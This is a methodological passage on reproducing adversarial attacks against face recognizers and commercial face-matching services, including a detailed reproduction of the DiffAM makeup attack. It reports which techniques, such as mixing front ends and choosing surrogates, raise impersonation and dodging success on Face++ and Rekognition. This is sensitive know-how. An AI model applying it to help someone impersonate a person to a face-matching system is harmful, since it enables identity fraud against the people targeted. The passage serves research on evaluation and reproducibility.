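| Old | 0.24, from the paper | 1.4% | 48% |
| Old | 0.26, recalibrated | 1.0% | 52% |
| New | 0.24, from the paper | 3.1% | 55% |
| New | 0.31, recalibrated | 1.0% | 70% |

A team that recalibrated the threshold only on the new dataset would compare 48% on the original dataset with 70% on the new one and report a 22-point difference. Of those points, 7 come from changing the photographs while keeping the paper's threshold of 0.24, and the other 15 come from raising the threshold to 0.31.

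The 7-point difference applies to a system that keeps its threshold at 0.24. At equal false accept rates, the difference is 18 points, from 52% to 70%. Razeghi distinguishes the two kinds of result by calling a rate at a threshold carried over from LFW a threshold-transfer quantity. In an impersonation test, recalibrating to the higher threshold would lower the success rate on the new photographs, which could hide a real increase.

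The margin of error for the 7-point difference is 4.4 points with 1,000 photographs in each dataset, but 11.3 points with 150 in each, which is too wide to tell the difference from chance. For the recalibrated rates, the bootstrap should resample the people used for calibration as well as the test photographs, because the threshold is also an estimate. The impostor pairs should resemble the test photographs, since Apila found that thresholds set on computer-generated faces could miss their targets badly on real ones.

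The threshold test in *Doctor Trigger* is a larger version of this layout, with three datasets and a fixed model. The paper cautions that enrolment strength also changed with one of the datasets, so the grid cannot separate the effect of enrolment strength from that of the dataset. A face attack test has the same problem if, for example, the new dataset has more reference photographs per person.

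To find out which property of the photographs matters, an experimenter has to change one at a time. *OODFace* (2024) does this for unattacked faces. It applies one kind of corruption at a time to LFW and two other datasets, at five levels of severity, and compares each recognizer's accuracy on the corrupted photographs with its accuracy on the originals.

The same approach would work for framing. Cropping FFHQ photographs from 256 to 220 pixels around the face before computing the attack would reduce their scale mismatch from 1.28 to about 1.10, the same as LADN's. The team would then rerun the attack and also recalibrate, because the crop removes background that makes strangers look alike. If the dodging rate on ResNet-50 rose most of the way from 31% to 87%, framing would explain most of the difference between the two datasets. If the rate barely changed, the team could then try matching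 pose or compression.

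## Changing the recognition model or commercial service

An attack that succeeds on all four commonly used recognizers may still fail on a fifth. Leave-one-out testing computes the attack without the target model, but the target can still closely resemble the surrogates. A commercial service's model may resemble them much less, and the operator can replace it at any time.

### What surrogates and targets have in common

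An attack carries over when the surrogate and the target respond to the same features of a face. This is more likely if the two networks have similar designs or learned from the same photographs. *Breaking High Confidence* gives some evidence. Its attack sends 100 prepared faces to the target system, uses the returned scores to estimate the victim's embedding on a surrogate, and generates a face from the estimate. With thresholds set for a false accept rate (FAR) of one in a million, the impersonation rates on LFW were:

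| Target | Design | Training photographs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | ResNet-100 | Glint360K | 76.83% |
| TopoFR | ResNet-100 | MS1MV2 | 89.27% |
| SphereFace-R | ResNet-100 | MS1MV2 | 84.93% (inferred) |
| ViT-KPRPE | Vision transformer | WebFace12M | 32.63% |

Glint360K and MS1MV2 both derive from an older dataset, MS1M. The transformer differs from the surrogate in architecture, training images and training objective, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

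The same attack can have very different effects even on two networks of the same design. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested LowKey and a similar tool called Fawkes. Both alter the photographs people post, so that a recognizer using them as references fails to identify those people in new, unaltered pictures. Fawkes 0.3 substantially raised the error rate only on its own surrogate, an Inception ResNet trained on CASIA-WebFace. It had little effect on FaceNet, an Inception ResNet trained on VGG-Face2. The faces were already aligned, so a different crop can't explain the result.

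Newer networks also tend to resist older attacks. LowKey worked on every conventional face recognizer in the test but largely failed on a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image-and-text model, that the team had adapted to faces. That model misidentified 16% of the test pictures of people who had used LowKey, compared with about 8% without any attack. In a separate test on object photographs, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered images to fool four networks typical of 2015. These images cut another 2015 network's accuracy from 76% to 8%, but a 2020 vision transformer's only from 83% to 57%.

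Tuning is another reason for caution. Researchers see an attack's results on all four recognizers while they choose step counts and loss weights, and they naturally keep the settings that work. Leave-one-out testing doesn't prevent this, because each recognizer is still used as a target during development. Recognizers not used during development give a fairer test.

### Three recognizers outside the usual set

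Parlayıcı and colleagues scored their attacked FFHQ photographs on three newer recognizers that were never used as surrogates. The table gives MI-FGSM's dodging rates on 1,000 photographs, each with four attacked versions. The last column comes from a separate set of 300 photographs without the FaceNet normalisation fault.

| Recognizer | Whole image | Aligned | Share of success lost | Share lost without the fault |
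|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.1% | 0.6% | 98% | 93% |
| MobileFaceNet | 58.9% | 5.9% | 90% | 71% |
| ResNet-100 | 32.6% | 0.7% | 98% | 91% |

Both columns of losses are well above the corresponding 56% and 36% on the four usual recognizers. The loss on the newer recognizers also depends on the photographs, ranging from 89% to 98% on CelebA-HQ and from 46% to 81% on LADN.

The team's own attack also did worse outside the usual four recognizers. Its average dodging rate on aligned faces was 86.0% on those four, but 25.8% on ResNet-50, 73.1% on MobileFaceNet and 20.5% on ResNet-100. MobileFaceNet may be the easiest of the three new targets because it has the same type of design as MobileFace, which was a surrogate for three of the four attacked versions.

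The paired cosine shift was also larger on the newer recognizers than on the usual four. The team reports ratios of 2.2 for MI-FGSM and 10.7 for its own attack. The 10.7 is misleading because MobileFace, one of the usual four, shifts in the opposite direction and brings their average close to zero. Without MobileFace, the ratios are about 1.8 for MI-FGSM and 2.3 for the team's attack.

Computing MI-FGSM through a random mix of whole-image resizing and alignment raised its success on aligned faces to 38.6% on ResNet-50, 62.2% on MobileFaceNet and 42.0% on ResNet-100. Much of the original failure therefore came from the front end. But the same version reached 74.6% on the usual four networks, so the change of network also matters.

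In the other test, they added the newer ResNet-50 to the surrogates and computed MI-FGSM through whole-image resizing only. The rate on ResNet-100 rose from 46.0% to 81.3% on whole images and from 6.0% to 23.0% on aligned faces. A surrogate closer to the target seems to help, although part of the gain may come from having five surrogates instead of four.

### Transfer that comes from a shared input size

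The earlier test with FaceNet showed that some of MI-FGSM's apparent transfer comes from surrogates and targets that sample the photograph at the same positions. When Parlayıcı and colleagues switched FaceNet from its usual 160-pixel grid to the surrogates' 112-pixel grid, the loss from alignment rose by 19 points to 28.5 (95% interval 22.0 to 35.0). FaceNet's weights had not changed, so the increase must have come from the grid. The loss for the team's own, smoother attack stayed the same.

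Results for the coarser 128 by 128 version of MI-FGSM are consistent with this. Its whole-image success rate on FaceNet was 70.7%, compared with 47.0% for the ordinary version. A pattern that depends less on one grid transfers better to a network that uses a different grid.

The three newer recognizers also take 112-pixel images, so their whole-image rates are probably inflated in the same way. Only one team has measured this effect on faces. Other teams could check their results by including at least one target with a different input size.

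### Face++ and Amazon Rekognition

Parlayıcı and colleagues also sent attacked photographs to two commercial services that compare faces, 99 to Face++ and 100 to Amazon Rekognition. They computed the attacks on IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace and used IR152 as the laboratory target for comparison. The Face++ threshold was set for a FAR of 1% on 300 impostor pairs. The Rekognition column uses Amazon's default threshold, a score of 80. Brackets give 95% intervals; those for Rekognition are Wilson intervals calculated from the published rates.

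| Attack | IR152, whole image | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% (7.1–20.2) | 8% (4–15) |
| MI-FGSM, mixed front ends | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% (46.5–66.7) | 54% (44–63) |
| Team's own | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% (51.5–71.7) | 18% (12–27) |
| Team's own, mixed front ends | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% (81.8–94.9) | 74% (65–82) |

Aligned faces predicted the services' results better than whole images did. For Face++, the average error was 7.2 points with aligned faces and 31.7 with whole images. For Rekognition, it was 23.8 and 48.2. However, the close match between 13.0% and 13.1% is partly luck, because it depends on the choice of IR152. Alignment weakens MI-FGSM far less on FaceNet, so a comparison with FaceNet might have shown no advantage for either front end.

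The Face++ threshold is also imprecise. At a FAR of 1%, only three of the 300 impostor pairs score above it, so the true FAR could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Face++ documents a threshold for a FAR of 0.1%, but at that threshold it accepted 1.7% of these pairs (interval 0.5% to 3.8%). A threshold's documented FAR may not hold on other photographs, whether the threshold comes from a service or a paper.

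### Why Rekognition gave no single threshold

Rekognition returns a score from 0 to 100 instead of a cosine similarity. The 300 impostor pairs had an average score of 0.94, and none scored above 10. Every threshold from 10 to 90 therefore accepts none of them, and each is consistent with a FAR below 1%. Even zero acceptances in 300 pairs leave an upper limit of 1.22% on the true rate, so the data can't rank these thresholds by FAR. The dodging rates, however, depend heavily on which one the team picks:

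| Threshold | Impostor pairs accepted | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, mixed | Team's own | Team's own, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| 50 | 0% | 5% | 38% | 10% | 53% |
| 80 | 0% | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |
| 90 | 0% | 13% | 65% | 32% | 78% |

The usual calibration recipe does return a number, 5.4, but it is far below any threshold that Amazon suggests.

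The shape of the score scale helps explain the empty range. *Breaking High Confidence* converts a Rekognition score $c$, divided by 100, into an estimated cosine similarity. With the paper's constants, the formula becomes

$$\cos \approx 0.25 - \frac{1}{25}\ln\left(\frac{0.99}{c - 0.00004} - 1\right)$$

By this estimate, scores of 10, 80 and 90 correspond to similarities of about 0.16, 0.31 and 0.34. Most of the scale therefore covers a narrow band of similarities that few pairs of strangers reach. The estimate's constants come from an earlier attack's code and may not fit the current service exactly.

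A threshold of 80 is probably much stricter than a FAR of 1%, which makes dodging easier. But MI-FGSM and the team's own attack did worse on Rekognition at 80 than on aligned faces in the laboratory at 1%. Rates at several thresholds are more useful here than a single rate, and raw scores are better still. MI-FGSM images scored 94.1 on average, and computing the attack through mixed front ends lowered that to 63.0.

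### A hidden front end and a hidden model

A low success rate on a commercial service can have several causes. The service may align the face, compress the upload or use a network unlike the surrogate models, and its developers may have trained that network on adversarial images. A team can change these factors one at a time in the laboratory, but it controls only the uploaded file when it tests a service.

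Comparing two attacks on the same photographs removes some of the uncertainty. Mixing front ends raised MI-FGSM's success by 43.4 points on Face++ and by 45.5 on Rekognition at a threshold of 80 (interval 35.4 to 55.6). The improvement is clear, but it doesn't prove that alignment was the obstacle. Part of the improvement comes from better transfer in general, since the same change also raised MI-FGSM's success on the newer recognizers by 8 to 24 points when they received whole images.

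Laboratory rules for choosing surrogate models may not hold for commercial services. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested 180 combinations of attack settings on four cloud services. Earlier laboratory work had favoured simpler surrogates and the VGG architecture, but on the services no architecture was consistently best, and a surrogate of medium depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones. The tasks were object recognition and gender classification, so the results are only indirect evidence about face matching.

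### Strict thresholds and a possible version change

The baseline in *Breaking High Confidence* is a 2024 attack that also reconstructs a face from 100 scores. The team wrote its own version and ran it against Rekognition, at the default threshold of 80, at 90, and at 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. These are the impersonation rates:

| Dataset | 80, published | 80, rerun | 90, published | 90, rerun | 99, rerun |
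|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 27.0% | 21.13% | 13.9% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| CFP-FP | 20.6% | 14.91% | 9.5% | 6.49% | 0.14% |
| AgeDB | 29.6% | 15.53% | 17.7% | 6.6% | 0.17% |

The baseline almost never succeeds at a threshold of 99. The paper's text gives an upper limit of 0.60% at this threshold, which is higher than any figure in its table. The reason may be that the reconstructed faces are not similar enough to their targets. On the public transformer recognizer, their average similarity was 0.33, while a FAR of one in a million required 0.52, and only about 0.2% of the faces passed. The paper's improved attack, which reconstructs faces more accurately, still reached 92.80% to 96.87% on Rekognition at 99.

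The rerun's rates at 80 and 90 are all below the published ones. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because the 5.9-point gap at 80 has a margin of error of about 2.2 points if both teams used LFW's 3,000 standard same-person pairs. *Breaking High Confidence* suggests a change in the service as the cause. On 5 March 2026, its team used version 7 of Amazon's face model, which was announced in December 2023. The original team's final manuscript was due in August 2023, so that team probably used version 6, announced in May 2022.

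The paper presents this explanation as a guess, and the new code is another possible cause. The conversion from scores to similarities could also be responsible, because the team kept the original constants. If version 7 maps similarities to scores differently, the estimates would be slightly wrong. The error can't be very large, because the improved attack succeeds with the same constants.

### Fawkes and Microsoft Azure

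The best-documented case of a service changing after a result was published involves the tool Fawkes. The paper that introduced it, *Fawkes* (2020), reports 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. The developers trained each service on altered photographs of themselves, then tested it on unaltered ones.

In *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, Janssen and Carton (2021) repeated the Microsoft test a few months later with Fawkes 0.3.1. They took 101 photographs of one of themselves, altered 70 to train Azure Face and kept 31 for testing. Azure identified all 31 correctly at every strength of alteration. Its average confidence fell from 96.6% with unaltered training photographs to 79.3% at the highest strength, so Fawkes still had some effect.

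This test covers only one person and can't isolate the cause, but the developers also noticed a change. NDTV reported that Emily Wenger, one of the developers, said Azure "suddenly somehow became robust" to their altered images. The University of Chicago, where the team worked, described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" with Azure. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the developers updated Fawkes after reporting evidence that Microsoft had trained Azure against it.

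An ordinary model upgrade could have had the same effect on Azure as deliberate training. In the offline tests by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, Fawkes 0.3 failed on every recognizer except its own surrogate, even though none of those recognizers had been trained against it. Those tests did not involve a service update, so they show only that an upgrade is a plausible explanation.

### Keeping a service result interpretable

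A team can't stop a service from changing, but it can make a change visible:

1. Record the date, operation, reported model version and threshold for every query, and save the raw score. A file that contains only "match" or "no match" would have hidden the drop in Azure's confidence.
2. Keep a fixed control set of same-person pairs, impostor pairs and attacked photographs, with checksums. Send it at the start and end of every session.
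3. Score the same files on a local recognizer with fixed weights. If the local scores stay the same but the service's scores move, the service has probably changed.
4. Run all the attacks under comparison in one session and alternate between them, so that an update can't affect only one.
5. Hold back some attacked photographs from early sessions, in case the operator trains on uploads.

A matching version number may not cover every part of the service, such as the face detector, so the control set is a better check. If scores change for both unaltered and attacked pairs, the operator has probably replaced the model or changed the score scale. If scores change only for attacked pairs, the new model may be more resistant to the attack, intentionally or not.

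Nobody should expect to repeat an old attack success rate on a commercial service, because the model behind it may have changed since the test. A different rate today therefore doesn't show that the original team made a mistake, and even a matching rate could come from a different model. Sometimes a rerun isn't possible. Microsoft requires new customers to apply for access to Azure's face recognition and to have their intended use approved, according to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Researchers who report a service's result should therefore also release the attacked files and their scores on a public recognizer, which other teams can still check after the service has changed.

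## Tracing a gap to its source: the DiffAM reproduction

Sometimes a gap remains after a team has matched the code, the front end, the threshold and the photographs. The most direct way to find its source is to exchange files with the original team, so that each team's evaluator scores the other's attacked images.

### Exchanging images and evaluators

Two sets of images and two evaluators make four combinations. These invented results are for an attack with a published success rate of 76%:

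| Original images, original evaluator | Original images, rerun's evaluator | Rerun's images, original evaluator | Rerun's images, rerun's evaluator | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 75% | 33% | 32% | Image generation |
| 76% | 33% | 75% | 32% | Evaluator |
| 76% | 55% | 53% | 32% | Both, in similar amounts |
| 76% | 34% | 33% | 32% | Both, and either one defeats the attack |
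| 76% | 31% | 30% | 75% | Each attack works only with its own evaluator |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because the two headline rates nearly agree. It could arise if each team computed its attack through its own resizing code, since some attacks fail when the resizing samples the image at different positions.

The first column also needs to be remeasured. If the original images now score 50% with the released evaluator, either the images or the evaluator differs from what produced the published 76%.

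Write $s(I,E)$ for the success rate of images $I$ with evaluator $E$, using $o$ for the original team and $r$ for the rerun. The gap splits into two parts:

$$s(o,o) - s(r,r) = \underbrace{s(o,o) - s(r,o)}_{\text{images}} + \underbrace{s(r,o) - s(r,r)}_{\text{evaluators}}$$

In the fourth row, this formula attributes 43 points to the images and 1 to the evaluators. Splitting the gap through $s(o,r)$ instead attributes 2 points to the images and 42 to the evaluators. A low rate for the rerun's images with the original evaluator therefore shows that the images differ, but it does not rule out a problem with the rerun's evaluator.

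Many teams release code without attacked images, which leaves the second column empty. The formula still works with the published rate in place of $s(o,o)$, provided that the released evaluator produced the published table. Other material can partly replace the images. For example, a rerun could use the original team's trained generator to produce images without repeating the training. Published image-quality scores show roughly how much the original attack changed each photograph.

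### Where the DiffAM gap arises

The DiffAM release contains the recognizers, the target photographs and five makeup references, but no attacked images. Parlayıcı and colleagues could therefore run only half of the exchange. They generated images with the released code and scored them with both evaluators:

| Recognizer | Published | DiffAM's evaluator | Rerun's evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 63.13% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
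| IRSE50 | 92.00% | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| FaceNet | 64.67% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| MobileFace | 83.35% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| Average | 75.79% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

The images account for 75.79 − 30.8 = 45.0 points and the evaluators for 30.8 − 31.6 = −0.8, which together make up the 44.2-point gap. The rerun's evaluator gave a slightly higher success rate than DiffAM's, so it cannot be the reason for the low rate.

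The two evaluators agree partly because both were designed to resize the whole photograph and use the inherited thresholds. Their agreement does not show whether 31% is a realistic success rate. With calibrated thresholds, the same images score 14.7%.

Parlayıcı and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from image generation. This is probably right, but it assumes that the released evaluator produced the published table. The version of the repository they read dates from October 2024, four months after the DiffAM paper was published, so the scoring code could have changed. A hundred of the original images would be enough to check this.

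### What the five makeups explain

The published rates average over five makeup references, but the release uses one by default. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran all five for one of the four target identities and scored them with DiffAM's evaluator. The last column gives Sun and colleagues' published average for each makeup. All figures are percentages.

| Makeup | IRSE50 | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet | Average | Published average |
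|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMY-060 (default) | 49 | 13 | 65 | 8 | 33.75 | 76.01 |
| XYH-045 | 58 | 15 | 59 | 3 | 33.75 | 78.23 |
| vFG137 | 62 | 27 | 66 | 9 | 41.00 | 77.91 |
| vRX912 | 67 | 21 | 61 | 5 | 38.50 | Not listed |
| XMY-254 | 81 | 29 | 85 | 16 | 52.75 | Not listed |
| All five | 63.4 | 21.0 | 67.2 | 8.2 | 39.95 | |
| Published, CelebA-HQ | 92.00 | 63.13 | 83.35 | 64.67 | 75.79 | |

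The share of the gap that the makeups close follows from three subtractions and a division:

- Distance with the default makeup: 75.79 − 33.75 = 42.04 points
- Gain from using all five: 39.95 − 33.75 = 6.20 points
- Share closed: 6.20 / 42.04 = 15%
- Distance left: 75.79 − 39.95 = 35.84 points

The 35.8-point gap is for one target identity, whose success rate started at 33.75%, while the 45.0-point gap above is based on the 30.8% average over all four identities. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show how much the extra makeups would narrow the overall gap. If the other identities gained as much from them, the overall rate would be about 37% and the remaining gap about 39 points. A full test would need 80 combinations of makeup, identity and recognizer, of which the team ran 32.

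The 15% may also be too high. The release and the paper's makeup comparison each have five makeups but share only three. The release has vRX912 and XMY-254 where the paper has vHX570 and vRX189, and XMY-254 is by far the most successful makeup in the rerun. The three shared makeups average 36.2%, which closes only 6% of the gap.

Sun and colleagues' results gave little reason to expect more, since their rate for the default makeup is less than 2 points below their average for all five. The choice of makeup matters surprisingly much in the rerun, where the averages span 19 points, compared with 3 in the paper. Using one identity and 100 photographs would add some spread, but probably not that much. The rerun's images may therefore differ from the originals in more than their average strength.

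### Evidence that the attack ran as released

A low rate could simply mean that the rerun broke the attack, so Parlayıcı and colleagues document what they changed. They edited no file in the repository. Instead, they launched it through a wrapper that makes four changes:

1. It restores an older default for loading model files in PyTorch.
2. It restores option names that newer versions of the Pillow image library have dropped.
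3. It does the same for two names in the NumPy library.
4. It recomputes some intermediate results during training instead of storing them, so that the job fits on a smaller graphics processor.

The first three changes should not affect the images. The fourth could if the network contained random layers, because the recomputed values would then differ from the originals. The team points out that the network has no random layers and that its normalisation layers do not depend on earlier passes.

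The logs also show that training ran to the end. The released code trains for four iterations and uses the adversarial objective only in the last. On IRSE50, the success rate after each iteration was 8%, 7%, 7% and 49%. The first three rates are close to the published 7.29% for unaltered photographs, so a run that stopped before the fourth iteration would have stayed near 7%.

Each run also wrote all 100 images and recorded no error. The team checked both because the released code catches its own errors, so it can exit normally after a failure.

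Parlayıcı and colleagues also report a mistake of their own and a run they discarded. That run used 50 training photographs instead of 200 and reached only 25% on IRSE50, because using fewer photographs also cuts the number of adversarial training steps. Keeping it could have made a weakness introduced by the rerun look like one in the release.

The mistake was the file-order error mentioned earlier. The team had saved the unaltered photographs in one order and the attacked ones in another, which made the average pixel change look like 60 brightness levels. The team fixed this by taking both sets from the release's own output, after which all 100 pairs matched.

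The paper's account of this error is confusing. It says that 98 of the 100 photographs "corresponded" before the fix, which can't mean that 98 were correctly paired. If 98 pairs had differed by about 18 levels, the other two would have had to differ by over 2,000 levels each to bring the average to 60, and the maximum is 255. The error should not have affected the success rate, because an impersonation test never uses the unaltered original.

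After the fix, the average change was 17.1 to 18.3 levels, which allows a rough comparison with the original images. Sun and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of how close two images are) of 20.53 decibels. That corresponds to a typical error of

$$\frac{255}{10^{20.53/20}} \approx 24 \text{ levels}$$

as a root mean square. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average absolute change is about 0.8 times that, or 19 levels. The published score covers two datasets, so the match is only approximate. Still, it suggests that the rerun changed the photographs about as much as the original attack did, but in ways that fooled the recognizers less.

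### What the checks leave open

These checks are good evidence that the released code ran with the settings in its instructions, but they do not show that those settings produced the published table. There is reason to doubt that they did, because the paper gives a learning rate of 0.000004 and 6 epochs (passes through the training photographs), while the command in the instructions from Sun and colleagues uses 0.000008 and 4 iterations. Parlayıcı and colleagues followed the instructions and do not discuss the difference.

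The difference between the released command and the paper's settings could greatly affect the success rate. If an iteration is the same as an epoch, and the first three always leave out the adversarial objective, then the released command trains the attack for one pass and the paper's settings train it for three. The success rate roughly halved in the discarded run, which used a quarter of the photographs, and this shows that the attack is sensitive to the number of adversarial steps. More steps might raise the rate well above 31%. But the released command uses twice the paper's learning rate, which could make up for some of the missing training. Testing this only requires changing two numbers in the command.

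The remaining gap also varies by recognizer. With all five makeups, it is 56 points on FaceNet and 42 on IR152, but 29 on IRSE50 and 16 on MobileFace. With XMY-254, the rerun's 85% on MobileFace exceeds the published average. The attack therefore works to some extent but transfers poorly to the harder targets. Scoring the images on the three surrogates would help explain why. A low success rate on them would suggest too little training, while a high rate would suggest a problem with transfer.

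With the default makeup, the rerun's rates on IRSE50 ranged from 2% to 64% across the four target identities, while the published rate is 92.00%. If the four groups of photographs are equal in size, each identity must have scored at least 68% in the original test, because the other three cannot exceed 100%. The 2% rate is below even the published rate for unaltered photographs, so a wrong target photograph or a failed training run is worth ruling out for that identity.

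| Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|
| Training length or learning rate | Use the paper's settings in the released command |
| Poor transfer | Score the images on the surrogates |
| A fault with one target identity | Check its photographs and training log |
| Different photographs | Use the published split of 1,000 photographs into four groups |
| Newer software | Run the release in the environment it specifies |
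| Different model files | Compare checksums with the original team |

The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the sampling error from using only 100 is far smaller. The rerun scored the same 100 photographs against all four identities, while the original test used a separate group for each identity. A future rerun should be able to match the original split, which is still in use, for example in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025).

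An error in the published table or in the release would also fit the evidence, but the rerun gives no reason to think that more likely than a difference in settings.

### Looking for other runs of DiffAM

Sun and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026, though the reproduction only came out in November. Several later papers include DiffAM in their comparisons, but none clearly provides independent confirmation.

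Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, list the same nine success rates for DiffAM as the original paper, to two decimal places, so they almost certainly copied them. They crop the face before scoring their own attack, while the DiffAM release resizes the whole photograph, so their average of 79.17% is not directly comparable with DiffAM's 77.88%. *DiffAttack* (2026) gives image-quality scores for DiffAM that match the published ones after rounding, so those look copied too.

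*Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) seems to include new DiffAM images, since it describes how DiffAM handles a request for blue eyebrows. However, it measures dodging, so its results cannot be used to confirm or contradict an impersonation rate of 75.79%.

In the Adv-CPG paper, Wang and colleagues also compare their method with DiffAM. They released no code, so the settings behind that comparison are unknown. If they generated new DiffAM images and still have them, scoring them with the rerun's evaluator would give a second result to compare with the 31.6%.

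### Reporting a gap that remains

A team that cannot explain a gap should say how large it is, what it has ruled out and under what conditions. For DiffAM, a fair summary would be:

DiffAM's released code, run with the settings in its instructions, reached an attack success rate of 30.8% by its own scoring. This test used 100 CelebA-HQ photographs, four target identities and one makeup. A second evaluator gave 31.6% on the same images. The paper reports 75.79%, on 1,000 photographs with five makeups. For one identity, using the five makeups in the release raised the rate from 33.8% to 40.0%. The paper's own training settings remain untested, and the cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

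This wording blames neither team, because the evidence supports neither "DiffAM does not work" nor "the rerun was faulty". Parlayıcı and colleagues cautiously describe the gap as one they "delimit rather than close", and say that the differences between the paper's protocol and the release's defaults are not defects in the release. Their stronger claim is that a number that changes so much with the makeup does not measure a stable property. That claim rests on one identity and a single run per makeup, whereas the published figure averages over four identities and five makeups.

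Before publishing, the team should send the original authors its command, logs and a few images, and ask for some of theirs. Someone who knows the code may need only minutes to spot a missing file or an outdated instruction. If the authors don't reply, the report can say so without treating their silence as an admission of error.

The release should let a third team take over the search. It needs:

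- the attacked images as lossless files, with the matching unaltered and target photographs or their file names
- the raw similarity for every comparison, so that others can apply a different threshold
- the thresholds, along with the front end and impostor pairs behind them
- the repository commit, the exact command and any wrapper or patch
- checksums for the model files, and a list of library versions
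- complete training logs, including those of discarded runs

Parlayıcı and colleagues promise to release their logs and about 1,300 lines of measurement code, but they do not mention the DiffAM images in their description of that code. Without those images, a third team would have to generate its own and could not tell whether it had repeated the rerun exactly.

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave images out. An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 0.2 megabytes, so 100 take about 20 megabytes. Even the full CelebA-HQ test, with 1,000 photographs, four recognizers and five makeups, comes to 20,000 images, or about 4 gigabytes. Getting permission to redistribute people's faces can be harder. Where a dataset's licence forbids it, a team may be able to share the images on request, or at least publish the trained generator.

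### Shared sets of attacked images

A fixed public set of attacked images would make part of this exchange routine. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) introduced an early example, TALFW. Zhong and Deng attacked photographs from LFW with a method that randomly switches off parts of the surrogate network during the attack, which has a similar effect to using several surrogates. The resulting pairs fooled four commercial services without querying them, and the set was made available to other researchers. More recent examples are RobFace and the data from a challenge at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics.

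Such a set differs from a shared code library like Yang and colleagues' RobFR, which provides datasets, models, attacks and evaluation code. Teams using a library still have to generate the images, so their settings and software versions can change the result. With fixed files, two teams that use the same recognizer and threshold should get almost the same rate. If they don't, the difference must come from their evaluators. A new team could run this test before generating any images of its own.

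A fixed set can't show whether someone's copy of DiffAM works, because it contains only the attacks its creators chose. It also becomes less useful over time, because images computed on older surrogates may fail on newer recognizers, and developers can train their systems on a public set until its success rate is no longer a good guide to new attacks. The choice of front end can also favour some images over others.

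These limits matter less if every attack paper releases a small set of its own attacked photographs. For DiffAM, 100 photographs per recognizer, with their similarity scores, would have filled the empty column in the exchange test and let Parlayıcı and colleagues check directly whether their evaluator reproduced the published rate.
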